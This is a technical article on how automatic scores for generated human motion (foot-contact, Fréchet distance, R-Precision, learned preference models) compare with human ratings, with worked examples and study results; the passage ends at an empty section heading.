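Dancers often slide their feet on purpose, which is why *EDGE* introduced the Physical Foot Contact score (PFC). It assumes that a body can speed up, slow down or turn only by pushing against the ground with a foot that isn't moving. For each frame, the software multiplies the acceleration of the body's centre of mass by the speeds of both feet, then averages:

PFC = (1/N) Σ (a/a_max) × v_left × v_right.

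a_max is the largest acceleration in the clip. Downward acceleration doesn't count, because gravity can cause it. A frame adds nothing to the score if either foot is still. Lower scores are better.

PFC gives a perfect score of zero to a figure that keeps one foot planted, however much the other foot slides. A character that glides across the floor at constant speed also scores zero, because its acceleration is zero. *EDGE* names two further limits. The score can't handle gymnastics, where the hands bear weight, and it doesn't account for the fact that dancers can sometimes use friction to change speed during a long slide. *POPDG* (2024) adds the head, hands and chest to the calculation, since PFC considers only the lower body.

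Because PFC divides by the largest acceleration in the clip, a glitch can improve the score. In a 150-frame clip where the body always accelerates at 2 m/s² and both feet slide at 0.5 m/s, the PFC is 0.25. If a glitch raises the acceleration to 20 m/s² in a single frame, every other frame's contribution falls to a tenth of what it was, and the PFC drops to 0.027, which is nine times better.

### Fréchet distance

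The best-known score for generated motion compares two collections of clips instead of judging clips one at a time. A neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers, its features. Software then calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features for the real clips (r) and the generated ones (g), and combines them:

distance = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½).

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The names FID, FGD and FMD mostly refer to this same calculation with different networks. With a single feature of standard deviation σ, it reduces to

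distance = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)².

Suppose the only feature is a clip's average forward speed, and that the real clips have a mean of 1.2 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.3. A generator whose smooth, natural walks have a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2 gets a distance of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. A second generator copies the real clips exactly, except that every joint jumps 3 mm up in one frame and 3 mm down in the next. Because the jumps are vertical, every clip keeps its forward speed, and the distance is zero.

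At 20 frames per second, these jumps alone produce a jerk of 8 × 0.003 × 20³ = 192 m/s³, about four times the average for real HumanML3D motion. Real networks produce hundreds of features, but a fault that changes none of them still leaves the score unchanged.

The formula also uses only means and covariances. If half the clips moved at 0.9 m/s and half at 1.5 m/s, the mean would again be 1.2 and the standard deviation 0.3, although no clip moved at an ordinary speed. The distance also does not depend on which clip goes with which prompt, so a generator that returned real motions for the wrong descriptions would score perfectly.

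Some dance researchers calculate the features with hand-written formulas instead of a network. *EDGE* checked one such version by measuring the distance between real test dances and the real training dances. The distance was 41.4, while the output of three generators scored between 12.75 and 24.82. Lower is better, so the score ranked real dancing last, which means it isn't measuring quality on that dataset. *EDGE* suggests that this happens because the features are superficial and the test set is too small.

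Two related scores measure variety with the same features. Diversity is the average distance between random pairs of generated clips, and multimodality is the average distance between clips made from the same prompt. Higher scores are not always better, since *EDGE* notes that jittery dances can have higher diversity than real ones.

### R-Precision and multimodal distance

For motion generated from text, developers also need to know whether a clip fits its description. They use a pair of networks trained together to give a motion and its description similar features. In the usual test, as *Beyond MoCap* (2026) sets it out, software ranks 32 descriptions by their distance from the generated motion. One is the prompt, and the other 31 belong to other clips. Then

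R-Precision (top k) = share of motions whose own description is among the k nearest.

Guessing would give 3% for the top 1. Multimodal distance uses the same features but no ranking. It is the average distance between a motion and its own description:

MM-Dist = (1/N) Σ ‖f_motion − f_text‖.

Real HumanML3D motions have a top-1 score of only 51%, probably in part because several of the 32 descriptions can fit the same walk. More strangely, many generators score higher than the real motions. In the comparison in *Think Before You Move* (2025), seven of the twelve generators with a top-1 score do so.

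*DiMo* (2026) attributes the problem to the networks, which more easily recognise motions similar to their training data. A generator can therefore score better by producing typical motions, while an unusual but correct recording scores worse. In its table, the generator MotionGPT3 scores 55.3% and has a smaller multimodal distance than real motion (2.73 against 2.97), although people mostly chose the real motion as the better match. *MotionGPT3* (2025) warns that differences between methods near or above the level of real motion may mean little. *Progressive Human Motion Generation Based on Text and Few Motion Frames* (2025) keeps the standard networks but adds scores from a new pair, because the standard ones have trouble telling real motion from the output of recent generators.

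### The perfect score of a frozen figure

A figure that stands still on the floor for the whole clip has no jerk, sliding, penetration or change in bone length, and its PFC is zero, so it scores at least as well as any real person on all of these measures.

Generators can drift towards moving very little. *Skeleton2Stage* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that scores based on a physics simulator favour slow or frozen dances, because these have fewer chances to go wrong and are easier for a simulated body to copy. Low fault scores are therefore hard to interpret without some measure of how much the figure moves. *T2MBench* (2026), a comparison of 14 text-to-motion generators, includes such a measure, based on joint speed. In that comparison, the generator DART does well on jitter and floating but is relatively weak on the amount of movement, so some of its apparent smoothness may come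 from moving less.

Different kinds of score can also rank the same generators in opposite orders. In Jia and colleagues' results, their generator has a much better PFC than an earlier one, Bailando++ (0.34 against 1.91), but a much worse Fréchet distance on movement features (63.6 against 21.7).

### Damaging motion on purpose

Researchers can test which flaws a score detects by damaging good motion by a known amount and checking whether the score gets worse. *Evaluating the Quality of a Synthesized Motion with the Fréchet Motion Distance* (2022) did this with random noise, spread over all the joints, concentrated in a few joints or limited to certain frames. Maiorca, Bohy and colleagues (2023), in *Objective Evaluation Metric for Motion Generative Models*, argue that such noise doesn't resemble the common errors in generated motion, so they used foot sliding and over-smoothing instead.

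To produce sliding at graded strengths, they progressively shrank a neural network that animates a dog. A smaller network can't learn the dog's different gaits properly and drifts towards an average pose, so the legs become stiff and the paws slide. To produce over-smoothing, they applied increasingly strong filters to recordings of people gesturing while talking. At the highest strength they illustrate, the speaker looks almost motionless.

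They then calculated Fréchet distances with features from two autoencoders, networks that compress a clip into a few numbers and then rebuild it. One used convolutions, which apply the same fixed filters along the whole clip. The other was a Transformer, which can give more weight to some frames than to others. They tested both on clips of 15 to 60 frames.

The Transformer-based distance rose with the amount of sliding at every clip length, and the convolutional one did at every length except 32 frames. Both distances also rose with the amount of smoothing, except in 15-frame clips, where they levelled off once the smoothing was strong.

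The convolutional version was also erratic when the clip length changed. It gave one gesture generator a distance of 18.5 with 30-frame clips and 79.8 with 32-frame clips of the same motion. The Transformer version gave 40.2 and 50.0. Anyone who uses such a score to compare systems should therefore keep the clip length fixed.

The sliding test is harder to interpret than the smoothing test. Shrinking the network made the dog's paws slide but also stiffened its whole body, so the distance may have risen because of the stiffness. A better test would change only the motion of the paws.

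*Dancing Stick Figures* (2026) tried cruder damage on 64-frame videos and compared hand-written measures of motion with a Fréchet distance based on a video network:

| Damage | Hand-written measures | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (real against real) | normal | 114.7 |
| Freezing the figure | all zero | 620.8 |
| Shuffling the frames | too much acceleration and jerk | 520.7 |
| Looping a short piece | too much acceleration and jerk | 418.2 |
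| Playing the clip backwards | unchanged | 120.1 |

The frozen figure gets perfect fault scores but the worst Fréchet distance of all, which is a good reason to report both kinds of score. Neither kind is much use for detecting reversed motion, because playing a clip backwards doesn't change the size of any acceleration or jerk, and it hardly changed the video network's features.

### The same Fréchet distance with less jitter

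Cohan and van de Panne compared scores on faults that generators produced by themselves. They studied models that turn random noise into joint positions in many small steps. At each step, the network can predict either the direction from noise to motion, which is the standard choice, or the finished motion itself. These are their results on HumanML3D:

| Motion | FID | R-Precision, top 1 | Jerk (m/s³) |
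|---|---|---|---|
| Real test motions | – | 0.500 | 48.9 |
| Predicts direction, simple solver | 0.149 | 0.499 | 120.2 |
| Predicts direction, adaptive solver (standard recipe) | 0.134 | 0.497 | 103.4 |
| Predicts finished motion, simple solver | 0.134 | 0.508 | 83.0 |
| The same, with more training on noisy inputs (recommended recipe) | 0.087 | 0.475 | 62.4 |

The second and third generators have the same FID, but the third has a fifth less jerk. The paper's headline result comes from an earlier stage of training. After 42% of its training, the recommended recipe had matched the first generator's final FID of 0.149 with about half the jerk.

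Cohan and van de Panne attribute the gap to the feature networks' training. The networks learn to match motions to captions, and a caption such as "a person walks in a circle" fits a steady walk and a trembling one equally well. Matching does not require information about trembling, so trembling has little effect on the features. R-Precision and multimodal distance use the same features and have the same weakness.

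However, the networks don't discard all of it. In another test, a change to the final steps left some of the original noise in the motion. The third generator's jerk rose from 83.0 to 576.3 m/s³, and its FID rose from 0.134 to 12.2. FID therefore responds to severe jitter, but not reliably to the moderate amounts that distinguish today's good generators.

Jerk can't replace FID either. Of the generators Cohan and van de Panne compared, MLD++ has the jerk closest to real motion, 53.9, but its FID of 2.31 is about 27 times that of the recommended recipe. They ran no study with viewers. They judged the jitter from their own videos and describe their measures as proxies for how good a motion looks.

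### A score can pass these tests and still disagree with viewers

A damage test usually varies one fault at a time, but a useful score must also compare clips with different faults. Suppose one score rises steeply with sliding and slowly with smoothing, and another does the opposite. Both pass the test because they rise with either fault. But they may disagree about whether a clip that slides is worse than one that is too smooth, and then only one of them can match viewers' judgment. A score may also respond to damage that viewers don't notice, such as the changes in angular momentum that viewers of acrobatics missed.

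Maiorca and colleagues therefore compared their distances with human ratings from the 2022 GENEA Challenge. For upper-body gestures, the rank correlation between distances and ratings was statistically significant at every clip length for the Transformer version, but only at some lengths for the convolutional version. For full-body gestures, the Transformer version's correlation was significant only with clips of 45 frames or more.

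The agreement between the distance and the viewers' judgments was moderate. For 60-frame upper-body clips, the published values give a Kendall correlation of about 0.48 across ten systems and real motion, so roughly three pairs in four fall in the same order under both measures. For full-body gestures, the system with the smallest distance ranked only sixth out of nine with viewers.

One upper-body system, USN, had a distance of 330, more than twice that of any other, although viewers rated it above six of the ten alternatives. Leaving USN out raises the correlation to about 0.63. The autoencoder also rebuilt USN's clips with an average error of 0.63, against 0.075 for the other systems. Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the network was trained on too little motion data, so plausible gestures unlike that data scored poorly.

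## Studies that compare scores with human ratings

A score based on recorded motion can penalise good movement that is missing from the recordings, as the gestures of USN showed. *A Data-Driven Approach to Quantifying Natural Human Motion* (2005), an early attempt to match a score to human judgment, carries the same risk. Liu Ren and colleagues trained statistical models only on recordings of real people. Each model assigns a probability to a new clip and classes the clip as unnatural if that probability is very low.

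The study tested the models on recordings kept out of training and on motion likely to look wrong, such as edited clips, clips with added noise and artificial transitions between recordings. It then compared the results with human observers' judgments. Because the task was yes-or-no, the researchers could plot hits against false alarms for every possible cutoff, much as in signal detection theory.

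Later studies use a harder test, checking whether a score rises and falls with human ratings when most clips are flawed to some degree.

### Five sources and 1,400 clips

Voas, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *What is the Best Automated Metric for Text to Motion Generation?*, compared automatic metrics with human ratings of motion generated from text. For each of 280 descriptions from HumanML3D, they took the original recording and the output of four generators from around 2022, giving 1,400 clips. Online workers rated the clips from 0 to 4 for naturalness and for faithfulness to the text, and the researchers averaged three ratings per clip. To catch careless workers, they hid five clips with agreed answers in every batch of 20.

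The study correlated each score with the human ratings at the model level, which has only five data points (one per source), and at the sample level, which uses all 1,400 clips. For errors and distances, where lower is better, a good correlation is close to −1.

| Score | Naturalness, model level | Naturalness, sample level | Faithfulness, model level | Faithfulness, sample level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
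| Root variance error | −0.91 | 0.01 | −0.93 | −0.01 |
| Joint position error | −0.23 | −0.25 | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| FID | −0.27 | – | −0.71 | – |
| R-Precision | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Multimodal distance | −0.30 | 0.01 | −0.21 | 0.03 |

Root variance error uses only the root joint, near the pelvis, so it measures whether the figure travels about as much as the recorded person did. It appears excellent for ranking sources but useless for single clips. Joint position error, which covers all the other joints, works better on single clips.

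A score can correlate at −0.91 on one level and 0.01 on the other because most of the variation between clips has nothing to do with which generator made them. If every source contributes the same number of clips, the sample-level correlation is

r = r_model × ab + r_within × √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)].

Here a² is the share of the variation in the score that lies between sources, b² is the same share for the ratings, and r_within is the correlation among clips from the same source. If a² is 4% and b² is 10% (invented figures), ab is about 0.06, and even a model-level correlation of −0.91 adds only −0.06 to the sample-level one. If the score is also unrelated to the ratings within each source, r_within is zero and the sample-level correlation stays at about −0.06.

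This is plausible for root variance error. How far a figure should travel depends far more on whether the prompt describes running or waving than on the generator. Averaging over 280 prompts removes most of that variation and leaves a small difference between the generators.

### How much five points can prove

Five points are very few for a correlation. The usual test converts a correlation r from n points into

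t = r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²),

and with n = 5, t has to reach 3.18 for p to fall below 0.05. Solving for r gives 3.18/√(3.18² + 3), or about 0.88. Root variance error passes this threshold. R-Precision doesn't, for either rating, although 0.82 would look impressive in most other settings.

Five data points also cannot show that one score is better than another. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between root variance error and naturalness runs from about −0.99 to −0.13, and the interval for FID runs from −0.93 to 0.80. The FID interval contains almost all of the other, so FID might be just as good.

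Some scores may have even fewer than five points. A recording has no error when compared with itself, and Voas and colleagues describe the recordings as a baseline for scores that need no reference, so they may have left the recordings out when they correlated the position and variance errors. If so, only the four generators remain, the threshold rises to 0.95, and root variance error misses it. If they included the recordings, one of the five points was easy to get right because its error was zero by definition.

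Voas and colleagues also tried many versions of the position and variance errors, with different weights for the root and with velocity or acceleration added. Some versions correlated above 0.99 with the ratings, but trying many versions makes a high correlation by chance more likely. With five data points and 20 independent scores that have no real relation to the ratings, there is a 64% chance that at least one correlates above 0.88 or below -0.88. Voas and colleagues acknowledge that their model-level results are vulnerable to chance, but still recommend the position and variance errors as the most reliable of the existing scores.

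The sample-level results are much more reliable. With 1,400 clips, a correlation of about 0.05 is significant, so the −0.25 correlation between joint position error and naturalness ratings is very unlikely to be due to chance. But joint position error accounts for only 6% of the variation in those ratings. R-Precision is at a disadvantage in this comparison because, for a single clip, it can only record whether the right description was among the nearest few.

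### MoBERT

The same paper introduces MoBERT, a score that did much better on single clips. The two networks behind R-Precision each reduce their whole input to a single list of features before any comparison. This may lose the order of the actions in a prompt such as "a person walks and then sits down." MoBERT instead processes the words and the motion together.

It describes every frame with 263 numbers, including the figure's travel, the joints' velocities and whether the feet touch the ground. Software cuts the clip into overlapping 14-frame (0.7-second) pieces and places them in one sequence with the words of the description. A Transformer can then relate any word to any piece of the motion, such as "sits" to the moment the hips drop.

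Voas and colleagues trained the network to output the probability that a description belongs to a motion. They paired each motion in the training data with its own description and with a random one from another clip. Many descriptions in HumanML3D are nearly the same, so a random one may also fit the motion. For this reason, the researchers gave less weight to random descriptions that resembled the motion's own.

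This version uses no human ratings. At the sample level, its correlation with faithfulness was 0.49, compared with 0.21 for the best existing score, and its correlation with naturalness was 0.32.

For a second version, they removed the output layer and fitted a regression from the network's internal features to the human ratings. They fitted it on 90% of the clips, predicted the ratings for the remaining 10%, and repeated this until every clip had a prediction. The correlations rose to 0.62 for faithfulness and 0.53 for naturalness.

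Part of this improvement may come from the regression recognising which generator produced a clip. It always trained on other clips from the same five sources, so it could learn what each generator's output typically looks like and predict that generator's average rating. If 10% of the variation in ratings lies between sources, as in the example above, predicting these averages alone would produce a correlation of √0.10, or 0.32. Voas and colleagues call the score's performance on substantially different motion speculative, so testing it on a second dataset is important.

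### The GENEA Challenge of 2022

In the 2022 GENEA Challenge, ten teams generated gestures from speech. *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* reports results for nine full-body systems, ten upper-body systems, and recordings of real speakers.

The organisers tested human-likeness and appropriateness in separate studies. In the human-likeness studies, 271 viewers watched silent clips and rated them from 0 to 100, with eight clips for the same stretch of speech on each page. In the appropriateness studies, viewers saw two clips by the same system, only one of which belonged to the audio, and chose the one that matched it better or called a tie. With ties split equally, viewers preferred the matching clip about 75% of the time for the recordings and between 51% and 61% of the time for the systems.

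Separating the questions reduced the correlation between the answers but did not eliminate it. The correlation between a clip's human-likeness rating and how often viewers chose it as the better match was 0.26 for full-body motion and 0.32 for upper-body motion, compared with just over 0.5 between the two ratings in 2020.

The organisers then checked five automatic scores. For each one they calculated how far a system's value lay from the value for the recordings, and correlated this difference with the median human-likeness rating. These are the Kendall correlations, where −1 would be ideal:

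| Score | Full body | Upper body |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet gesture distance | −0.49 | −0.51 |
| Difference in the distribution of speeds | −0.36 | −0.40 |
| Average acceleration | −0.36 | −0.26 |
| Canonical correlation with the recorded poses | −0.36 | 0.11 |
| Average jerk | −0.09 | −0.11 |

Only the Fréchet distance is significantly related to the ratings, with p values of 0.048 and 0.029. It isn't clearly better than the scores ranked just below it. With ten sources, a Kendall correlation has a standard error of about 0.25 when there is no true relationship, and the gap between −0.49 and −0.36 is only half that.

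Counting the recordings as one of the sources also strengthens the Fréchet distance's correlation with the ratings, because their distance from themselves is zero by definition and viewers rated them near the top. Without them, the published values give correlations of −0.42 for full-body motion and −0.45 for upper-body motion, and neither is significant. For jerk in the full-body test, removing the recordings changes the correlation from −0.09 to 0.08, which is slightly in the wrong direction. Leaving out USN instead, whose Fréchet distance was again far larger than any other system's, strengthens the upper-body correlation from −0.51 to −0.67. With so few systems, one unusual entry can change the conclusion about how well a score matches human ratings.

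### Half the jerk and the same rating

A few of the full-body results show how the scores go wrong:

| Source | Median human-likeness | Average jerk | Speed difference | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 70 | 31,300 | 0 | 0 |
| FSA | 71 | 14,600 | 0.041 | 3.2 |
| FSC | 53 | 5,130 | 0.125 | 16.4 |
| FSB | 30 | 27,200 | 0.050 | 16.3 |

FSA had less than half the jerk of the recordings, but viewers rated it as high as the recordings or slightly higher. FSB came within 13% of the recordings' jerk and got a rating of 30. Choosing between the two by how closely they matched the recorded jerk would therefore favor FSB, although viewers preferred FSA. FSC had a sixth of the recorded jerk, and viewers still rated it far higher than FSB.

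FSB could match the recordings' average jerk for the wrong reason, such as trembling. That average is also a doubtful target, because the recordings contained finger-tracking errors that probably raised their jerk. FSA's developers had picked out the best parts of the training data by hand, so their system had fewer of these errors to reproduce.

For the same reason, FSA's high rating doesn't mean that it moved better than a person. Viewers preferred it to imperfect recordings of human motion on a character without eyes or a mouth, and its rating of 71 was well below 100, which stood for completely human-like motion.

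The Fréchet distance separates FSA from FSB, but it gives FSB and FSC nearly the same value, although viewers rated them 23 points apart. Mistakes like this are common when the Kendall correlation is only about −0.5.

Of the five scores, only canonical correlation could reflect how well gestures fit the speech, because it compares each generated clip with the recording for the same words. Its Kendall correlation with appropriateness was −0.49 for upper-body motion, which was significant, and −0.38 for full-body motion, which was not.

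### Results that do not carry over

A correlation found in one study is hard to apply to another, even when both use a score with the same name. In *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard*, Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2024) point out that gesture researchers often train their own feature networks for the Fréchet distance without checking whether the features matter to viewers. Some researchers use a ready-made network whose training data contained very little gesturing. Even with the same network, the distance changes with the number of clips.

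Human studies could make up for this if they compared the same systems. But of the 276 possible pairs among 24 recent gesture generators, developers had directly compared only 19 in studies with human viewers. For another 55 pairs, developers had compared each system with the same third one.

The choice of test data can also change how generators rank. *MIBURI* (Mughal, Dabral and colleagues, 2026) reports Fréchet distances for six generators on motion from one speaker and on motion from 23 speakers. MambaTalk ranked second with one speaker and last with 23, while the paper's own system, also called MIBURI, rose from fourth to first. Some of these changes may reflect real differences in motion quality, since several generators had to be retrained for the larger test. In a separate study, viewers preferred MIBURI to GestureLSM, which matches the ranking for 23 speakers but not the ranking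 for one.

### Thirteen scores and five questions

In October 2026, Milkin and colleagues compared 13 scores with five separate ratings. They used 60 generated clips, made by four systems from the same 15 stretches of speech. No score did well on all five questions. The table below gives the size of the rank correlation for the best single score, and for a weighted combination of all 13:

| Rating | Best single score | Its correlation | Combination |
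|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | smoothness compared with the recording | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Absence of animation errors | smoothness compared with the recording | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Motion diversity | coverage | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Speech timing | coverage | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Match with the speech's content | coverage | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The smoothness score is a version of log dimensionless jerk. It matched human ratings much better than average jerk had in the GENEA Challenge, perhaps partly because it corrects for the length and size of the movement. It also shows whether a clip is smoother or jerkier than the recording. Clips that were smoother than the recording tended to get higher ratings, but a score that penalised any departure from the recorded smoothness would have marked them down.

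Coverage is the share of recordings that have at least one generated clip close to them in a network's feature space. It uses no information about the speech, so it can't measure speech timing. It probably matches human ratings well because the system with the lowest coverage also had the least convincing gestures overall.

That system is GestureLSM, whose coverage was 0.010, against 0.066 to 0.073 for the other three. Its motion was also much less smooth than the recordings, while the others were about as smooth or smoother. Viewers generally rated GestureLSM lowest. A score that separates it from the rest will therefore correlate with the ratings across all 60 clips, even if the score can't rank two clips from the same system. In the formula above, this is the case where a and b are large. Correlations within each system would show how much of the agreement remains without the differences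 between systems.

Beat consistency measures how closely the beats of the gestures follow the beats of the speech. Averaged over the full test set, it ranks the four systems in the same order as viewers of the silent clips generally did. Across the 60 clips, however, it correlates negatively with all five ratings. A developer who saw only the system averages would think it an excellent score, but would tend to pick worse clips by using it to choose among several.

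Two of the scores were meant to measure meaning. The older one, which compares speech and motion in a learned feature space, did not correlate significantly with any rating. For the new one, Milkin and colleagues took moments where the real speaker made a meaningful gesture, such as pointing, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classify what the generated figure did instead. The score falls each time Gemini classifies the generated motion as a plain rhythmic beat. It correlated at 0.39 with the ratings of both speech timing and content, and weakly or not at all with the ratings of silent clips. Coverage correlated more strongly, but the new score does at least correlate with ratings of the quality it is meant to measure.

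The combinations still need to be tested on a system that was not used to fit them. Each has 14 fitted numbers, which Milkin and colleagues estimated from 59 clips before predicting the sixtieth. Those 59 always included 14 clips from the same system as the sixtieth and three other versions of the same speech. The gains over the best single score are only 0.01 to 0.08, and they could disappear on a fifth system. Milkin and colleagues also note that the 60 clips are not independent.

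### When the recordings come last

Voas and colleagues found that R-Precision ranked sources fairly well, but *DiMo* reports nearly the opposite for newer generators. People saw a text prompt with two or three unlabeled motions side by side, in random order, and picked the one that best fitted the text. They chose the real recording over MotionGPT3 in 74% of 200 comparisons, and over DiMo, the paper's own generator, in 60% of another 200. In 1,060 comparisons between three generators, they chose DiMo 39.6% of the time, MotionGPT3 32.8% and the older MotionGPT 27.6%.

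| Source | Order by human choice | R-Precision, top 1 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 1 | 51.1% | 0.002 |
| DiMo | 2 | 52.8% | 0.047 |
| MotionGPT3 | 3 | 55.3% | 0.208 |
| MotionGPT | 4 | 49.2% | 0.232 |

R-Precision reverses the human ranking of the top three but still places MotionGPT below the other two generators, as people did. FID ranks all four in the same order as people did, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the recordings are bound to come first on FID and the other three can be ranked in only six ways. DiMo's developers also ran the study, and its results favour their system.

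FID did surprisingly well, given that people were asked about fit to the text and FID doesn't depend on the text. Viewers may have rated the more natural motion as a better fit to the prompt, as viewers in the 2020 GENEA Challenge did with speech. If so, R-Precision might be a somewhat better measure of fit to the text than these choices suggest. But MotionGPT3's higher score still wouldn't be a sign that it follows descriptions better than the people whose movements the descriptions record.

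The Fréchet distance also disagreed with human ratings in a study by Meta. In *Seamless Interaction*, Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues (2025) generated the movements of one partner in a conversation and showed viewers the result next to video of the other, real partner. In the body study, 105 people compared pairs of 20-second clips. They hardly distinguished models A and B from real motion, and they liked model E much less.

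In the paper's automatic tests, the corresponding designs have Fréchet distances of 2.52 for A, 1.73 for B and 0.89 for E, so A, the design viewers liked best, has the worst score. However, the viewers saw preliminary versions, which may have differed from the tested models, so the result is only tentative evidence that the metric disagrees with human ratings.

A clearer comparison in the same study used real motion that Agrawal and colleagues had shuffled between conversations. Viewers ranked this motion below everything else, yet its Fréchet distance from the real recordings would be zero, since shuffling doesn't affect that score.

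Real motion wasn't a perfect standard for the viewers either. The researchers had extracted it from video, so it had some jitter, sliding and hands that merged with the body. In earlier studies, they had also noticed that people tend to prefer lively synthetic behaviour to real behaviour in which little happens. A score that treats the recordings as ideal can't reflect this preference.

The researchers compared two scores directly with viewers' choices, but only for faces. Viewers' preferences for lifelikeness had a Pearson correlation of 0.56 with differences in a Fréchet distance for facial features and −0.31 with differences in a lip-synchronisation score. Better clips have a lower Fréchet distance but a higher lip-synchronisation score, so the opposite signs mean that either both scores match the viewers' preferences or both contradict them. The paper doesn't state which clip's score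 the researchers subtracted from the other's, so readers can't tell which is the case.

### Why a score can rank weak generators well and strong ones badly

A narrower range of quality is enough to weaken a good score. Suppose a score equals a generator's true quality plus an error of fixed typical size, and correlates at r = 0.90 with quality among generators that range from poor to good. Among later generators, quality varies only u = 0.25 times as much, while the error stays the same. The correlation among them is then

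r′ = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²) = 0.225/0.49, or about 0.46.

If quality and error are normally distributed, the score used to rank 86% of pairs correctly and now ranks only 65%. The score is unchanged and its errors are no larger, but the differences in quality within pairs have become smaller than those errors.

This explains why a score becomes unreliable, but it would reverse the order only if it rises with a quality that no longer improves the motion. Weak generators often fail to produce a recognisable version of the requested action, so a higher R-Precision usually means a better motion. *DiMo*'s results table lists scores of 42.4% for TM2T and 49.1% for MotionDiffuse, two of the four generators that Voas and colleagues tested, both below the 51.1% for real motion. Above 51.1%, a generator can raise its score mainly by making its motion more typical than that of real people, which viewers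 have no reason to prefer.

Aiming for the value of real motion instead of the highest value wouldn't fully fix this, because values equally far above and below that of real motion aren't necessarily equally bad. In *DiMo*'s comparison, it would correctly place DiMo (1.7 points from real motion) ahead of MotionGPT3 (4.2 points away). But it would also move MotionGPT (1.9 points away) ahead of MotionGPT3, even though people preferred MotionGPT3.

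Faults also become subtler as generators improve. When a generator freezes, drifts or performs the wrong action, nearly every feature of the motion changes, so almost any network will detect it. Good generators differ in smaller ways, such as moderate jitter, which FID did not reliably reflect in Cohan and van de Panne's tests. Scoring more clips won't help with such faults, because averaging reduces random error but doesn't make the network sensitive to what it misses.

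The small sample may be a simpler explanation for Voas and colleagues' low figure for FID. They had only a few hundred clips per source, too few for a stable estimate of how hundreds of features vary together, and they say that more clips might improve the result. Their study therefore can't show that FID was worse for the generators of 2022 than it is for those of 2026.

To check whether a score still works for current generators, researchers need new human ratings, preferably for many generators. With 20 generators, a Pearson correlation needs to reach only 0.44 to be significant, half the value needed with five. If the score's weights are fitted to human ratings, researchers also need to exclude all of a generator's clips from the fitting before testing the score on that generator.

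## Scores learned from human choices

Researchers can train a network on people's judgments instead of choosing a formula and then checking whether people agree with it. The second version of MoBERT did this with ratings of 1,400 clips. Later projects have collected many more judgments, mostly as choices between clips. The Bradley–Terry model turns those choices into a score for every clip.

### The Bradley–Terry model

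The model gives each clip a score s and predicts how often viewers will prefer clip A to clip B from the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If A scores 1.73 higher than B, viewers should prefer A in 1/(1 + e^−1.73), or about 85%, of comparisons. If the scores are equal, they should prefer A in 50%. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve in a different unit, and a gap of 1.73 is about 300 Elo points.

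Nagy and colleagues used this model to give each gesture generator one rating. A preference model uses a network to calculate the score from the motion, so it can also score clips that nobody has judged. For each pair in the training data, the loss is −ln P, where P is the probability that the network's current scores give to the choice people made. The loss is 0.16 if the preferred clip scores 1.73 higher than the rejected one, and 1.89 if it scores 1.73 lower. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss, which pushes the scores of preferred clips up and those of rejected clips down.

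The model's predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a score of zero has no meaning by itself. The model also assumes that a single scale can represent viewers' preferences. If viewers prefer A to B 85% of the time and B to C 85% of the time, it predicts that they will prefer A to C 97% of the time. People who mind sliding feet in one comparison and stiff arms in another may not be that consistent, in which case no set of scores can fit all their choices.

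### MotionPercept and MotionCritic

*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* presents MotionPercept, a collection of human choices, and MotionCritic, a preference model trained on it. Ten annotators answered 18,260 questions, each showing four 60-frame clips. The four clips in each question came from the same generator and prompt but started from different random noise. The annotators didn't see the prompt, so they judged naturalness rather than fit to the text.

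When an annotator picked the best of four clips, the researchers recorded three pairs, each with the chosen clip preferred over one of the others. Questions about the generator MDM supplied 46,740 pairs for training and 5,823 for testing. MotionCritic takes the rotations of 24 joints and the body's path through space, and outputs a single number.

A score is right about a pair if it ranks the annotator's choice higher, and guessing would be right half the time. The researchers also tested every score on clips from a second generator, FLAME:

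| Score | Right on MDM clips | Right on FLAME clips |
|---|---|---|
| MotionCritic | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Ground-contact rule | 71.8% | 69.8% |
| Jerk | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| Physical Foot Contact | 64.8% | 66.0% |
| Acceleration | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| Joint position error | 62.7% | 58.4% |
| Floor penetration | 53.6% | 55.6% |
| MoBERT | 49.4% | 52.4% |

MotionCritic's lead over the rules is large, but it varies with the action. It was right on 94% of walking pairs but 78% of eating pairs, and the ground-contact rule did better on sitting (90% against 86%). Adding the rules to MotionCritic barely improved its accuracy. A small network that combined it with acceleration, jerk, ground contact and Physical Foot Contact reached 85.2%, against 85.0% for MotionCritic alone on the same pairs.

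MoBERT's overall accuracy was close to chance, but its accuracy on individual actions ranged from 70% for drinking to 19% for lifting a dumbbell. On the dumbbell clips it gave the worse motion the better score about four times out of five, so its scores contain information about these motions, but for some actions they run opposite to human judgments. One likely reason for the poor overall result is that both clips in a MotionPercept pair come from the same generator. If MoBERT's earlier success came partly from recognising which generator had made a clip, that ability would not help here.

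MotionCritic can also find bad recordings in the real data that a Fréchet distance uses as its ideal. The researchers sorted 1,190 real motions from the HumanAct12 dataset into five groups by MotionCritic score, then asked five new volunteers to compare clips from different groups. The volunteers' preferences followed the MotionCritic scores, but the groups' Fréchet distances did not. The lowest-scoring group contained faulty recordings.

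In another test, viewers compared 120 pairs, each containing a HumanAct12 recording and a clip generated by MDM. They preferred the generated clip in 62.5% of pairs and the recording in 15.8%. MotionCritic's ranking conflicted with theirs in 12.5%. A score that rewards closeness to these recordings would push a generator towards motion that viewers like less.

### What the 85% measures

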